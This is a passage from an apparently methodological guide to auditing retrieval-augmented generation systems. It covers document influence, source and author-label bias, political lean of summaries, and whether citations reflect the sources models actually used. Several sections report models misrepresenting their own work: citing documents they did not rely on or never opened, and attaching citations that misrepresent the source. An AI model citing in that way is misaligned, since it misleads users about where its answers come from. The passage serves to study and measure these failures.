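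The names for these mismatches imply that the retriever's ranking was right. Randl and colleagues' own analysis gives reason to doubt this, because both embedders relied heavily on matching keywords. Nouns and names made up more than 70 percent of the most influential words for one embedder and about half for the other. A generator that ignores a document with the right name but no useful content is correcting the retriever. Other mismatches may occur because several passages contain the same fact, so it matters little which one the generator uses. For a question about who wrote the film *May*, for example, the retriever returned passages from the film's Wikipedia page.

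Correct answers tended to have higher alignment. On PopQA, they were more than twice as likely to have a high WARG score as a low one, and on QAMPARI more than four times as likely. This is a correlation, and easy questions could produce both good rankings and correct answers. WARG also doesn't measure lean. If the retriever's top documents all report job losses and the generator relies on them, WARG will be close to 1 even though the answer is one-sided.

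### Finding what earns a document its weight

Once an investigator knows that one paper had three times the influence of another, they can test why with matched edits, which work like the matched pairs for testing retrievers:

| Feature | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The order of the documents | Every word of their text |
| Author label | "Written by a person" or "written by AI" | The text and the order |
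| Named source | Swap the names of two publishers | The findings and methods |
| Style | Rewrite a technical passage in plain language | The claims, numbers and length |
| Agreement with memory | Reverse the finding of an invented study | The methods, source and wording |

The last test needs invented studies because the model may recognise a real one and recall what it found.

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, swapping two documents changed the gap between women and men, so document order can matter. Randl and colleagues found little sign of an order effect with ten short documents. All three generators relied more on the early documents when they were in ranked order. When the researchers shuffled the documents, average influence was about the same at every position, which suggests that the generators had relied more on the early documents because of their content.

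In another test, Randl and colleagues put five random documents first and five retrieved ones last, and the generators still tended to rely on the retrieved ones. The documents averaged 50 to 90 words, and they suggest this is why their results differ from earlier findings that models neglect parts of long contexts. An average over many questions can also hide effects on single answers. If moving a document to the front raises its influence on half of the questions and lowers it by the same amount on the other half, the average won't change.

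The model that measures influence can have its own position bias. Patel and colleagues tested this on 30 questions with two relevant sources each. MaxShapley's agreement with human labels was 0.12 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the relevant sources came first than when the order was random. Patel and colleagues therefore shuffle the sources before every call.

**Author labels.** In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models treat a document differently when its label says that a human or a language model wrote it. They used 500 questions each from Natural Questions and MS MARCO, with only one document per question containing the answer. In one condition, that document had the human label and the others had the machine label. The other condition used the same documents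 with the labels reversed.

All three models cited the correct document more often when it had the human label. These are the results for documents that people had in fact written, from Natural Questions:

| Model | Cited the right document, human label | Cited the right document, machine label | Answer correct, human label | Answer correct, machine label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77.2% | 71.8% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
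| Llama 3 8B | 77.6% | 69.6% | 80.8% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4 | 74.0% | 70.6% | 78.4% | 79.4% |

Citation differences were larger on MS MARCO, at 9 to 15 percentage points. The same preference appeared when a language model had rewritten all the documents, so the models were responding to the label rather than the style of the text. This is consistent with the finding that some retrievers favour machine-written text, because those retrievers were not given labels.

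The labels changed the citations more clearly than the answers. Accuracy changed by 0.8 to 2.4 points, and for GPT-4 it was slightly higher with the machine label. A model might use the same document under both labels but cite it less often when it is labeled as machine-written. An investigator could test this by repeating the experiment and removing the document under each label to measure its influence on the answer.

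Swapping the findings of two sources can distinguish a preference for a source from a preference for a conclusion. For example, the context might contain two invented studies of equal quality, one from a university and one from a trade association. In the first version, the university study finds job losses and the trade association study finds none. In the second version, the findings are reversed. The investigator alternates the order of the studies so that position can't explain the result.

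Suppose the answers average +0.5 in the first version and +0.3 in the second. If *m* is the lean towards job losses whichever study reports them, and *x* is the extra pull of the university study, then

*m* + *x* = 0.5 and *m* − *x* = 0.3

so *m* = 0.4 and *x* = 0.1. In this case, most of the skew comes from a preference for the conclusion, and changing the source names would not remove it. The investigator can then compare *m* with the closed-book answer. If both lean towards job losses, the model's memory is a likely cause, though the wording of the question could also contribute.

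This comparison is safer than measuring each study's influence separately. If the closed-book answer scores +0.8, a study that agrees with it can raise the score by at most 0.2, while one that disagrees could lower it by as much as 1.8. The agreeing study would appear to have little influence even if the model gave it full weight.

### When unequal weight is justified

Fair weights need not be equal, so an investigator needs a reference for how much influence each document should have. If two sources answer yes-or-no questions and make mistakes independently, the best weight for a source that is right a fraction *r* of the time is proportional to log(*r* / (1 − *r*)). A source that is right 90 percent of the time should then get about five times the weight of one that is right 60 percent of the time. A generator that treated them equally would give the weaker source too much weight.

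Track records like these exist only for questions with known answers. For a disputed question, an investigator can ask experts to set the weights. The experts should see each study's methods but not its findings, because otherwise they may rate a study higher when they agree with the findings. They should also set the weights before anyone measures the generator's influence scores.

The author-label experiment had a clear reference, since only one document contained the answer and its text was the same under both labels. A model that cited it less often because of the machine label made a mistake. A label can still be useful evidence when the reader can't check the content. If machine-written articles about the minimum wage contained more errors than others, a generator could reasonably give them less weight.

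Without expert weights, an investigator can test whether the generator applies the same standard to both sides. This takes four invented studies, a strong and a weak one that find job losses and a strong and a weak one that find none. The table gives the share of influence each study has in two imaginary generators:

| Study | Generator 1 | Generator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, finds job losses | 0.40 | 0.50 |
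| Strong, finds none | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Weak, finds job losses | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Weak, finds none | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Generator 1 gives strong studies four times the weight of weak ones, whatever they find. Experts might prefer a ratio of three or six, but a different ratio wouldn't favour either side in this set. Generator 2 also gives strong studies more weight, but it weights a weak study that finds job losses as heavily as a strong one that finds none, which differences in quality can't explain.

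The preference could still be justified. The model may have seen hundreds of papers on the minimum wage in training, and if most of them found job losses, a sensible reader of those papers would also want stronger evidence from a study that found none. Generator 2 is biased if the answer should reflect only the supplied documents. If the answer should reflect the whole literature, the investigator has to compare the model's prior lean with an expert reading of that literature to judge whether it is biased.

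## Test the summary the model writes from fixed evidence

A generator can use every document it reads and still write a conclusion that misrepresents them as a group. To test for this, an investigator gives it a fixed set of documents whose overall direction is known and compares the answer's direction with the set's. Since the test involves no retrieval, any difference must come from weighting, synthesis or the model's memory.

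### One set in many orders

Suppose the set has ten papers on the minimum wage. Five score +1 on the claim that raising it reduces employment, and five score −1. The investigator shuffles the papers, asks the question, scores the answer, and repeats this perhaps 50 times. The generator's lean is the average score of the answers minus the average score of the papers, which is 0 here.

The spread of the scores matters too, because the scores can average 0 even when the answers lean towards whichever side comes first. Models also vary their answers to identical prompts, so the investigator should run one order many times and check whether shuffling the evidence adds to this variation.

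The question has to be neutral. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested models on health questions and found that they answered correctly most often when the user's wording already assumed the correct answer. Wording that assumed the opposite often outweighed helpful documents.

### Changing the balance in steps

A balanced set reveals only some faults. The investigator should also vary the number of papers on each side and plot the answer's score *R* against the set's average *b*. If the points lie roughly on a line,

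*R* = *s* · *b* + *o*

where *s* is the slope, or sensitivity, and *o* is the offset. An answer that reflects the set has *s* = 1 and *o* = 0. The table shows three invented generators that don't:

| Papers supporting the claim, out of ten | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the set | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Constant offset (*s* = 1, *o* = 0.3) | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
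| Flat line (*s* = 0, *o* = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exaggerated slope (*s* = 1.5, *o* = 0) | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.9 |

The generator with the offset leans towards job losses whatever papers it is given, so its summary favours the claim even when only four of the ten papers support it. The flat generator always describes the evidence as evenly split. The generator with the exaggerated slope describes a majority as near-unanimous. A balanced set of papers reveals only the offset, and with eight supporting papers the offset and the exaggerated slope produce the same score.

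A steep slope can be appropriate. Suppose each paper is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, and nothing else favours either answer. If eight of ten papers support a claim, the probability that it is true is about 99 percent. A model asked for a verdict should then be almost certain, but a model asked to describe the research should still report that two papers disagree. The investigator has to decide which of these tasks the system has before scoring it.

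In *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) ran both tests on film reviews and on medical reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that summarises clinical trials. They shuffled each set of documents 100 times (ten times for GPT-4, to save money). The sentiment of the film summaries varied with the order, though less for GPT-4 than for most other models.

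They then took films with mixed reviews and deleted the positive reviews in steps of 10 percent until none were left, before doing the same with the negative ones. The summaries changed less than the reviews did. For many models, the summaries' sentiment also jumped between high and low without reflecting the smaller shifts. A straight line fitted to the average would hide this pattern.

GPT-4 did well on the original sets of reviews. The critics' overall score for a film accounted for 81 percent of the variation in the sentiment of GPT-4's summaries, compared with 70 percent for summaries written by people. On the altered sets, GPT-4's figure fell to 46 percent. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that models may have memorised the original summaries, or that deleting strong reviews made the task harder. A model that has memorised a film's reputation could pass the test on original reviews without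 weighing any of them, so altered or invented sets are safer tests.

*MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested nine newer models with arguments on up to 107 disputed issues. The models had to pick a side after reading no arguments, equal numbers for each side, three for one side and one for the other, or arguments for one side only. Each condition used six neutral wordings and 15 runs per wording, with the arguments in random order.

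Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether to take down historic statues when it had no arguments to read. With three arguments for removal and one against, it favoured removal in 93.3 percent of runs. With one for and three against, it opposed removal in only 59.4 percent. On a scale from −1 (against removal) to +1 (for removal), the two sets of arguments average +0.5 and −0.5, and the model's answers average +0.87 and −0.19 if every run picked a side. The line through these two points has a slope of 1.05 and an offset of +0.34. The positive offset means the model leaned towards removal once it had arguments to read, possibly because the arguments for removal were stronger.

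Llama 3.1 405B always opposed the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, when it read only arguments against the law. Adding one argument in favour cut this to 6.7 percent of runs, even though most of the arguments were still against the law. All five models that took the full test also had issues on which one-sided arguments didn't change their answer.

The documents in a graded set should be independent. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models documents that contradicted their initial answers. Paraphrases of one document reversed 70 to 77 percent of the answers, and distinct documents reversed 63 to 68 percent. An eight-to-two set made by paraphrasing one paper would therefore measure the effect of repetition as well as balance.

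The same study shows why it helps to look at individual questions. After reading roughly nine documents per question, Llama 3.1 70B's average probability of answering "yes" barely moved, from 0.681 to 0.688. But its answer changed on 12 percent of the questions, so shifts in opposite directions had probably cancelled out in the average.

### Political slant in news summaries

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, applied the balanced test to political news. They grouped 742 articles into 181 events, each covered by left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. For the test they used equal numbers of articles from each group, in random order, and had 13 models write summaries. A classifier then estimated how much of the output leaned each way. An even summary would score about 0.33 for each group. These are seven of the 13 models:

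| Model | Left | Centre | Right | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.414 | 0.211 | 0.375 | −0.039 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.251 | 0.093 | 0.656 | +0.405 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.307 | 0.199 | 0.495 | +0.188 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.382 | 0.053 | 0.564 | +0.182 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.541 | 0.065 | 0.394 | −0.147 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.483 | 0.041 | 0.475 | −0.008 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.266 | 0.223 | 0.511 | +0.245 |

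The centre's share was between 0.041 and 0.223 for all 13 models. The larger Gemma models leaned furthest right, the Llama models leaned moderately right, and the smallest Qwen model leaned furthest left. Larger models were not consistently more balanced. The smallest Gemma model was the most balanced in its family, while the largest Qwen model had the largest centre share of any model but leaned right.

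The last column, calculated from the other three, shows what a single stance score can miss. Qwen 2.5 3B scores almost exactly 0 because its summaries balance left against right, but they leave out nearly all centrist content, which makes up only 4 percent of its output.

The differences between models are better supported than the low centre shares, because a classifier that rarely labels anything centrist would produce low centre shares for every model. To rule this out, an investigator can run the classifier on the original articles and check that it labels about a third of the material centrist. The article labels are also rough, because they come from ratings of whole outlets. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that human checks would help show how the classifier's errors affect the results.

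They found no significant effect of order in 195 comparisons between randomly ordered sets of articles and sets that began with a left, centre or right article. About ten of these tests should have come out significant by chance alone at the usual 5 percent level. Finding none suggests that the tests were not very sensitive, which can happen when a test ignores that both conditions cover the same events. The result is therefore weak evidence against the order effects that DeYoung and colleagues found.

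Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, had four models write neutral summaries of 1,018 reports from centrist outlets. They then used an embedder, rather than a political classifier, to compare each summary with left-leaning and right-leaning articles on the same event. Most summaries were about equally similar to both. Gemini's were slightly closer to the right-leaning articles than GPT's were, by 0.005 on the similarity scale. Similarity between texts on the same event depends heavily on shared facts, so this method could miss a difference in emphasis. The models also summarised only one article at a time, so they didn't have to reconcile competing accounts.

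### Whether summaries follow medical evidence

Medical reviews provide a better reference point, because experts have already weighed the same studies. DeYoung and colleagues used Cochrane reviews to test whether a summary reported a significant treatment effect when the pooled statistics showed one. GPT-4's summaries matched the statistics in 64 percent of cases. The researchers then removed studies from 139 reviews with conflicting evidence so that the pooled result changed, and the match rate fell to 53 percent. The program that classified the summaries was itself unreliable, since its results matched the statistics for only 69 percent of summaries written by people.

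Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, removed this problem by using multiple-choice answers. They turned 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions and gave 24 models the studies behind each question. The choices were that an outcome was higher, lower or no different with a treatment, that the effect was uncertain, or that the data were insufficient. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers' conclusions on 62 percent of the questions.

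Polzak and colleagues also had DeepSeek V3 answer each question from one study at a time. When every study on its own led to the reviewers' answer, the model was right 92 percent of the time using all the studies together, compared with 41 percent when none did. They interpret the difference as a failure to question weak studies. Some of these questions may also be hard because several small studies can be inconclusive separately but show an effect when combined.

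Systems that pool the numbers explicitly may do better. The automated systematic review pipeline in *LUMEN* (2026) matched the direction of published analyses on all 13 outcomes that could be compared. For heart failure drugs, it reproduced four published effect estimates to within 1 percent. With only 13 outcomes, though, a system that was right 80 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of a perfect score. Matching the direction also doesn't show that the written conclusion has the right degree of confidence.

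*MetaSyn* (2026) provides another set of reviews with known conclusions, which annotators labelled positive, negative or mixed. The mixed label includes both conflicting results and findings of no effect. An investigator would need to separate these, because "the studies disagree" and "the treatment does nothing" are different conclusions.

### Omission, overstatement and false balance

A summary can get the overall direction of the evidence right and still leave out the disagreement. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) tested this with summaries of conflicting peer reviews of 104 scientific papers. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated four existing methods between 2.43 and 3.64 for recognising conflict, and the study's own method 4.56. Coherence ratings were much closer, between 3.62 and 3.94, so how well a summary reads is a poor guide to whether it omits a dispute.

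An answer can overstate the evidence by generalizing too far. Clemens and colleagues studied fast-food jobs in California after the industry's minimum wage there rose to $20. The sentence "Raising the minimum wage reduces employment" leaves out the industry, the place and the size of the increase. An investigator can't detect this by labeling answers pro, neutral or con, but can list the limits stated in the documents and count how many appear in the answer.

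Models may also drop uncertainty. In the tests by Polzak and colleagues, models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". They often chose a more definite answer that seemed plausible. The researchers also tried a prompt with instructions to summarise each study's design and population and grade its evidence first, but models still did worse when fewer studies agreed with the reviewers.

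False balance is the opposite error, and an instruction meant to prevent bias can cause it. Yang and colleagues tell the generator to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally. If eight papers support a claim and two oppose it, a model that followed this literally would compare the best paper on each side and report a tie. The instruction also says the answer should reflect disagreement if the question is genuinely contested, so the model has to decide whether it is. Running the graded test with and without the instruction shows whether the instruction flattens the line.

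### Separating synthesis from weighting

To find out where a wrong conclusion arises, the investigator can ask for a verdict on each document first and for the conclusion afterwards. Suppose a generator scores +0.6 on four equally good papers, two on each side. The test has three steps:

1. Give the model one paper at a time, in separate conversations, and ask which way it points. Wrong verdicts mean that the model misread the papers.
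2. If the verdicts are right, give the model all four papers, ask for a verdict on each, and then ask for a conclusion. If the answer still scores +0.6, the fault lies in how the model combines the papers.
3. Give the model only the four correct verdicts, state that they deserve equal weight, and ask it to write the conclusion.

If the last answer scores +0.1, the model can write a nearly balanced conclusion when given the weights, so most of the skew probably came from weighting. If it scores +0.5, the skew comes mainly from synthesis. This division between weighting and synthesis is approximate because the last prompt also removes the papers' text, including any vivid wording that influenced the model.

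Asking the model how much weight it gave each paper is not a good substitute. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each one to check. The model was right on 26 percent of 200 questions. With about nine documents per question, guessing would be right about 11 percent of the time.

### Why the extra step can change the answer

The verdicts a model writes become part of the context for its conclusion. The model may then use a paper it would have ignored, or count verdicts equally even though one study was much larger than the rest. It may also stick to an early verdict for consistency. The investigator could then be diagnosing an answer that the original system would not have written.

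Studies of step-by-step reasoning show that intermediate text can matter. In *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, Parihar and Cheng had Llama 3 8B fill a blank with either a stereotypical or an anti-stereotypical word. In one sentence, for example, the choice was whether Julius rescued "men" or "women" in distress. Higher scores mean a stronger preference for the stereotype:

| | Answers directly | Reasons first |
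|---|---|---|
| No documents | 2.72 | 2.77 |
| Wikipedia passages | 2.33 | 3.41 |
| Web pages | 2.31 | 3.53 |

Reasoning barely changed the score without documents but raised it sharply with them. The score rose for all ten types of bias, and the increase was largest for disability, from 2.82 to 5.06 with Wikipedia passages. Parihar and Cheng suggest that writing out the reasoning gives the model explicit justifications for stereotypes. But these results come from single runs of a small model on word choices, and the reasoning prompt also told the model to cite supporting documents.

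The scoring formula allows another explanation. For each sentence, the score is

max(0, log *P*(stereotype) − log *P*(anti-stereotype))

so a preference for the anti-stereotype counts as 0, however strong it is. Suppose the differences for two sentences are +1 and −1. The average score is 0.5. If reasoning makes the model more confident in both choices, so that the differences become +2 and −2, the score doubles to 1.0 although the model favours stereotypes no more often than before.

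This might also explain why Naphade found almost no effect. Reasoning changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point in those tests, but the average could stay almost the same even if some answers moved towards "yes" and others towards "no". An investigator should therefore compare individual answers with and without reasoning.

Parihar and Cheng also cut the model's reasoning short at several points and made it answer from what it had written so far. On a small sample, these early answers matched its final answer only 60 percent of the time, so the conclusion often depended on how much reasoning the model had done.

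A control run can show whether the verdict step has this effect. The investigator asks for the conclusion three times: directly, after the model gives a verdict on each paper, and after it writes a neutral sentence about each paper's subject. If all three answers score the same apart from normal variation, the diagnosis probably applies to the original system. If only the verdicts change the score, judging the papers changed the conclusion. If the neutral sentences change it as much as the verdicts do, the cause may be that the model had to attend to every paper.

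## Check whether citations show the sources the model used

Investigators can remove documents or build a balanced set only if they control what the model reads. Those who have only the finished answers often score the lean of each cited source and average the scores instead. That average describes the evidence behind the answers only if the model cites the documents it relied on.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

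In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call a citation faithful if it is correct and the cited document was in the context and causally affected the statement.

In Wallat and colleagues' example about the capital of Germany, one document states that it is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If it writes "Berlin" from memory and then cites the first document, the citation is correct but not faithful. If it cites the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is neither correct nor faithful. The researchers use the term **post-rationalization** for attaching a source after the answer is formed. A reader can't detect it when the citation is correct, because the text is the same as in the faithful case.

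Some systems are designed to write the whole answer first and then run a separate search for pages that support it. Those citations can help a reader check the answer, but they can't show where it came from.

An auditor who treats citations as a record of what the system retrieved can misjudge where bias enters. Suppose a generator receives four papers on the minimum wage, two on each side, but its training has biased it toward the claim that raising the wage reduces employment. It makes that claim and cites only the two papers that agree. The retrieved papers average 0, but the cited papers average +1, so the auditor would blame the retriever, and replacing it wouldn't help. The auditor could also miss bias in the retriever. If the system retrieves three papers that find job losses and one that finds none, and the answer cites one of each, the cited papers average 0 even though the retrieved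 papers average +0.5.

### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization by adding a few irrelevant words to a document. If a model cites documents for their content, those words shouldn't attract a citation. The test has four steps:

1. The model reads five documents and answers a question with citations.
2. The investigator copies a short statement from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and adds it to a document that the model didn't cite for that statement.
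3. The model answers the question again with the altered document in its context.
4. The investigator checks whether the model now cites the altered document for the copied statement.

They ran this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. When they planted the words in a random document, the model cited it in 12 percent of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57 percent for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55 percent for documents it had cited for something else. The copied statement reappeared in only 63 to 70 percent of the new answers, and the 12 percent figure counts only those answers.

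These are raw rates. Without a run that leaves out the planted words, nobody can tell how many of the citations the words caused.

### What the control changes

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added that run in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They used Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They copied the four consecutive words with the most letters from each cited sentence, added them to the end of another passage, and asked the model again.

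In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited the article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in the context.

The effect of planting is the difference between two rates:

effect = *P*(cites the passage | words planted) − *P*(cites the passage | words not planted)

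The second rate depends on which passage receives the words.

Deleting the words planted in an uncited passage restores the original context exactly. The model always picked its most probable next token, so it would repeat its original answer, which didn't cite this passage for the sentence. The control rate is therefore 0, and the raw rate equals the effect.

Using a passage from another question changes the passage as well as the words, so Khan and Bhuyan had to measure how often models cited such a passage without the planted words. The models did so in 17 of 7,625 cases, or 0.2 percent.

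**A passage may be cited for another sentence.** Khan and Bhuyan picked passages that the original answer had cited, so the control rate is 100 percent if any citation of the passage counts. After they planted the words, the rate was 79 to 90 percent, which looks like widespread post-rationalization without the control but is a drop of 10 to 21 points. When they counted only citations attached to the copied sentence, planting the words raised the rate by 11 to 20 points, though only one dataset had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations of the copied statement, so this artefact needn't explain their 55 percent.

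Khan and Bhuyan's main results come from planting words in uncited passages. The first column of figures is for the original Qwen model. The others are for three search agents that developers had trained from it by rewarding correct final answers:

| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
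| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

In the original model, about one in seven citations moved on Natural Questions and HAGRID, one in 11 on QAMPARI, and one in 35 on RAGTruth. RAGTruth uses web pages rather than Wikipedia and has longer answers, but four datasets are too few to tell which difference explains its lower rate.

These rates are far below the 57 percent for Command R+. Part of the gap may come from the citation format. Command R+ can attach several documents to one statement, so it can cite the altered document and keep the original citation. Khan and Bhuyan allowed one citation per sentence, so a citation to the altered passage had to replace the original one. The models, prompts and copied words also differed.

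Training on correct answers brought no detectable gain. The only significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search scored 3.0 points lower than the original model. The reward depends on the final answer and, for R-Search, on steps in the search, so citing the wrong passage doesn't reduce an agent's reward.

The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of about 7 percentage points, so it could have missed smaller shifts that still matter. Seven points is half of the original rate on Natural Questions, and the original rate on RAGTruth was too low to fall that far. The confidence interval for Search-R1 on Natural Questions runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse. Khan and Bhuyan also gave every model the same five passages and turned off searching, so the agents might cite differently when they choose their own sources.

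### What a moved citation proves

The planting test shows that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a document, but not that the model ignored the document it cited originally.

Khan and Bhuyan concede that a moved citation could also count as following instructions. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and after planting, the cartoon summary does contain the words "Heath Ledger plays the". They haven't checked by hand how often this reading fits.

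There is also a deeper problem, which is that a model may write the answer in one way and choose the citation in another. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, find signs of this inside a Llama model, where the decision to cite seems to rest heavily on matching names and to run in parallel with answering. In an idealised case, the planting test would give these results:

| Where the answer came from | The model cites by matching words | The model cites by meaning |
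|---|---|---|
| The cited document | Citation moves | Citation stays |
| The model's memory | Citation moves | Citation stays |

The two rows are the same, so the test can show how the model picks citations but not where its answer came from. A model might get Ledger's role from his article and still pick its citation by matching words, while a model that answers from memory might cite the best document and pass every time.

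For each row, the investigator can also remove the originally cited document. If the sentence about Ledger becomes much less probable without his article, the article influenced it, even if the citation can be moved. If the probability barely changes, the model could have written the sentence from memory or from another document. The investigator can then remove every document that contains the fact. If the model still gives the same answer, it doesn't need those documents.

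Removing documents can also reveal influential ones that the answer doesn't cite. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a question about whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists as evidence. The researchers then removed each of the ten retrieved documents, one at a time. One of the two cited documents had only a weak influence, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or its citations. A change in the citations alone counted, so this doesn't mean that the seven uncited documents supplied the answer.

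### Changing a fact instead of removing it

Removing a document can't show that a fact came from it if the model also learned that fact in training. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, instead replace a number, usually a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages. If the model then gives the false number, they conclude that it used the passages. If it gives the original number, that number came from its training.

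By this test, Qwen 2.5 7B, the model that Khan and Bhuyan started from, gave 8.2 percent of its answers from memory. Across five sizes of Qwen, the share rose from 1.2 percent in the smallest to 13.3 percent in the largest, and in Llama 3.1 8B it was 15.7 percent. The models cited passages for these answers about as often as for the rest. Qwen 7B, for example, attached a citation to all 35 answers from memory and to 96 percent of the answers from the passages.

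An investigator could test the sample answer on the minimum wage by changing "3.5 percent" to "2.5 percent" wherever it appears in the paper by Clemens and colleagues. The false number should be believable. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, Qwen 7B answered from memory in 4.6 percent of cases, compared with 16.3 percent when they moved dates by 120 to 200 years. The investigator also has to change the number in titles. In an early version of the study, a passage could keep the heading "2016 Summer Olympics" while its text gave another year. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

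Abbas and colleagues then used the results to test other methods. Leave-one-out was only weakly able to distinguish whether an answer came from memory or from passages, with scores of 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ContextCite, which they ran on Qwen 7B, scored 0.51.

Entailment checks did no better than chance, which shows that the checkers missed altered numbers. The researchers had removed the original number from every passage in the test, so any passage cited for an answer from memory contradicted that answer, and a good checker should have noticed. Abbas and colleagues argue that such checks can't work because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is true of ordinary answers, but it can't explain this result.

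The replacement test has limits too. Without any passages, Qwen 7B could produce the original number for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of those. The model may use its memory when the documents match it and follow the documents only when they differ. All 191 count as coming from the passages, so the test may understate how often the model uses memory in ordinary answers. The test also works only for claims with a number to change. To test a conclusion such as "costs jobs", an investigator would have to reverse the findings of an invented study.

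### Citations in deployed products

Many citations in commercial products fail the simpler test of correctness. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, sent 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to ten search models from five companies. They downloaded the cited pages and had a judge model compare each page with the sentence that cited it. Of 761,495 citations, 30.6 percent misrepresented their source. The rate ranged from 12.3 percent for Claude Haiku to 44.9 percent for the worst model. In most of these cases, the page didn't contain the claim at all.

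The judge agreed well with human annotators (kappa of 0.79 or higher). The downloads are a weaker point because the researchers could retrieve only 58 percent of the pages. Seo and colleagues call their failure rates lower bounds because forums, which they expect to be among the worst sources, often blocked the downloads. That argument applies better to their separate ratings of source quality than to misrepresentation. A downloaded page may also lack text that the search tool gave the model, which would make some sound citations look wrong.

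Other audits give different figures. *DeepTRACE* (2025) reports citation accuracy of 40 to 80 percent for AI search and research tools. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes a benchmark in which scores ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but that factual support was the weakest part of their citations and that searching more weakened it further.

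An incorrect citation can't be faithful, so unsupported citations are enough to show that not every citation can be treated as a record of use. The model may still have used the page it cited in those cases.

Citation counts also leave out pages that the model read but didn't cite. In data from Strauss and colleagues, Perplexity's models left half of the pages they read uncited. In the same data, 16 percent of answers had no logged page visits, although search was on. Citation rates also change quickly, or at least differ with how researchers collect the answers. Gemini's answers rarely had a clickable citation in early 2025, but *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports that only 15.6 percent of Gemini's answers had no citations, compared with 30.8 percent for ChatGPT and 95.8 percent for Perplexity. An audit of Perplexity's citations in that sample would therefore cover only about 4 percent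 of its answers.

A model may also cite a page it never opened. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, checked the logs of two agents that write research reports. GPT-5.6 Luna had opened 19 percent of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 had opened 2 percent. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. In *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026), the search consultancy RESONEO counted 58,000 web addresses that ChatGPT retrieved, 5,000 that it cited and 760 that it opened. RESONEO advises companies on search visibility, so its figures deserve some caution. If they are roughly right, an auditor who scores the lean of whole pages is mostly scoring text the model didn't see. A snippet from the CBO report might contain the estimate of lost jobs but nothing about higher pay.

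The number of citations a source gets can depend on its layout. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, recorded searches by GPT-5.4 and picked pairs of pages that supported the same fact. They rewrote one page in each pair two ways, as plain prose and as structured text with headings and lists, then had the model write the answer again from the recorded search. The structured version received 0.5 more citations per answer than the prose version, while the other page in the pair lost almost none. It wasn't clear whether structure also made the model more likely to cite a page at all. If think tanks on one side of the wage debate publish bulleted summaries and the other side publishes papers in prose, a citation count could lean towards the think tanks because of their layout.

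Selvam and Ghosh also repeated some runs without changing anything, and 15 percent of the decisions about whether to cite a page flipped. Khan and Bhuyan could assume a control rate of 0 because their models always gave the same answer to the same prompt. Anyone who tries the planting test on a commercial product whose answers vary has to rerun the unaltered context many times and subtract the citation changes that occur anyway.

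### How much of a source audit is in doubt

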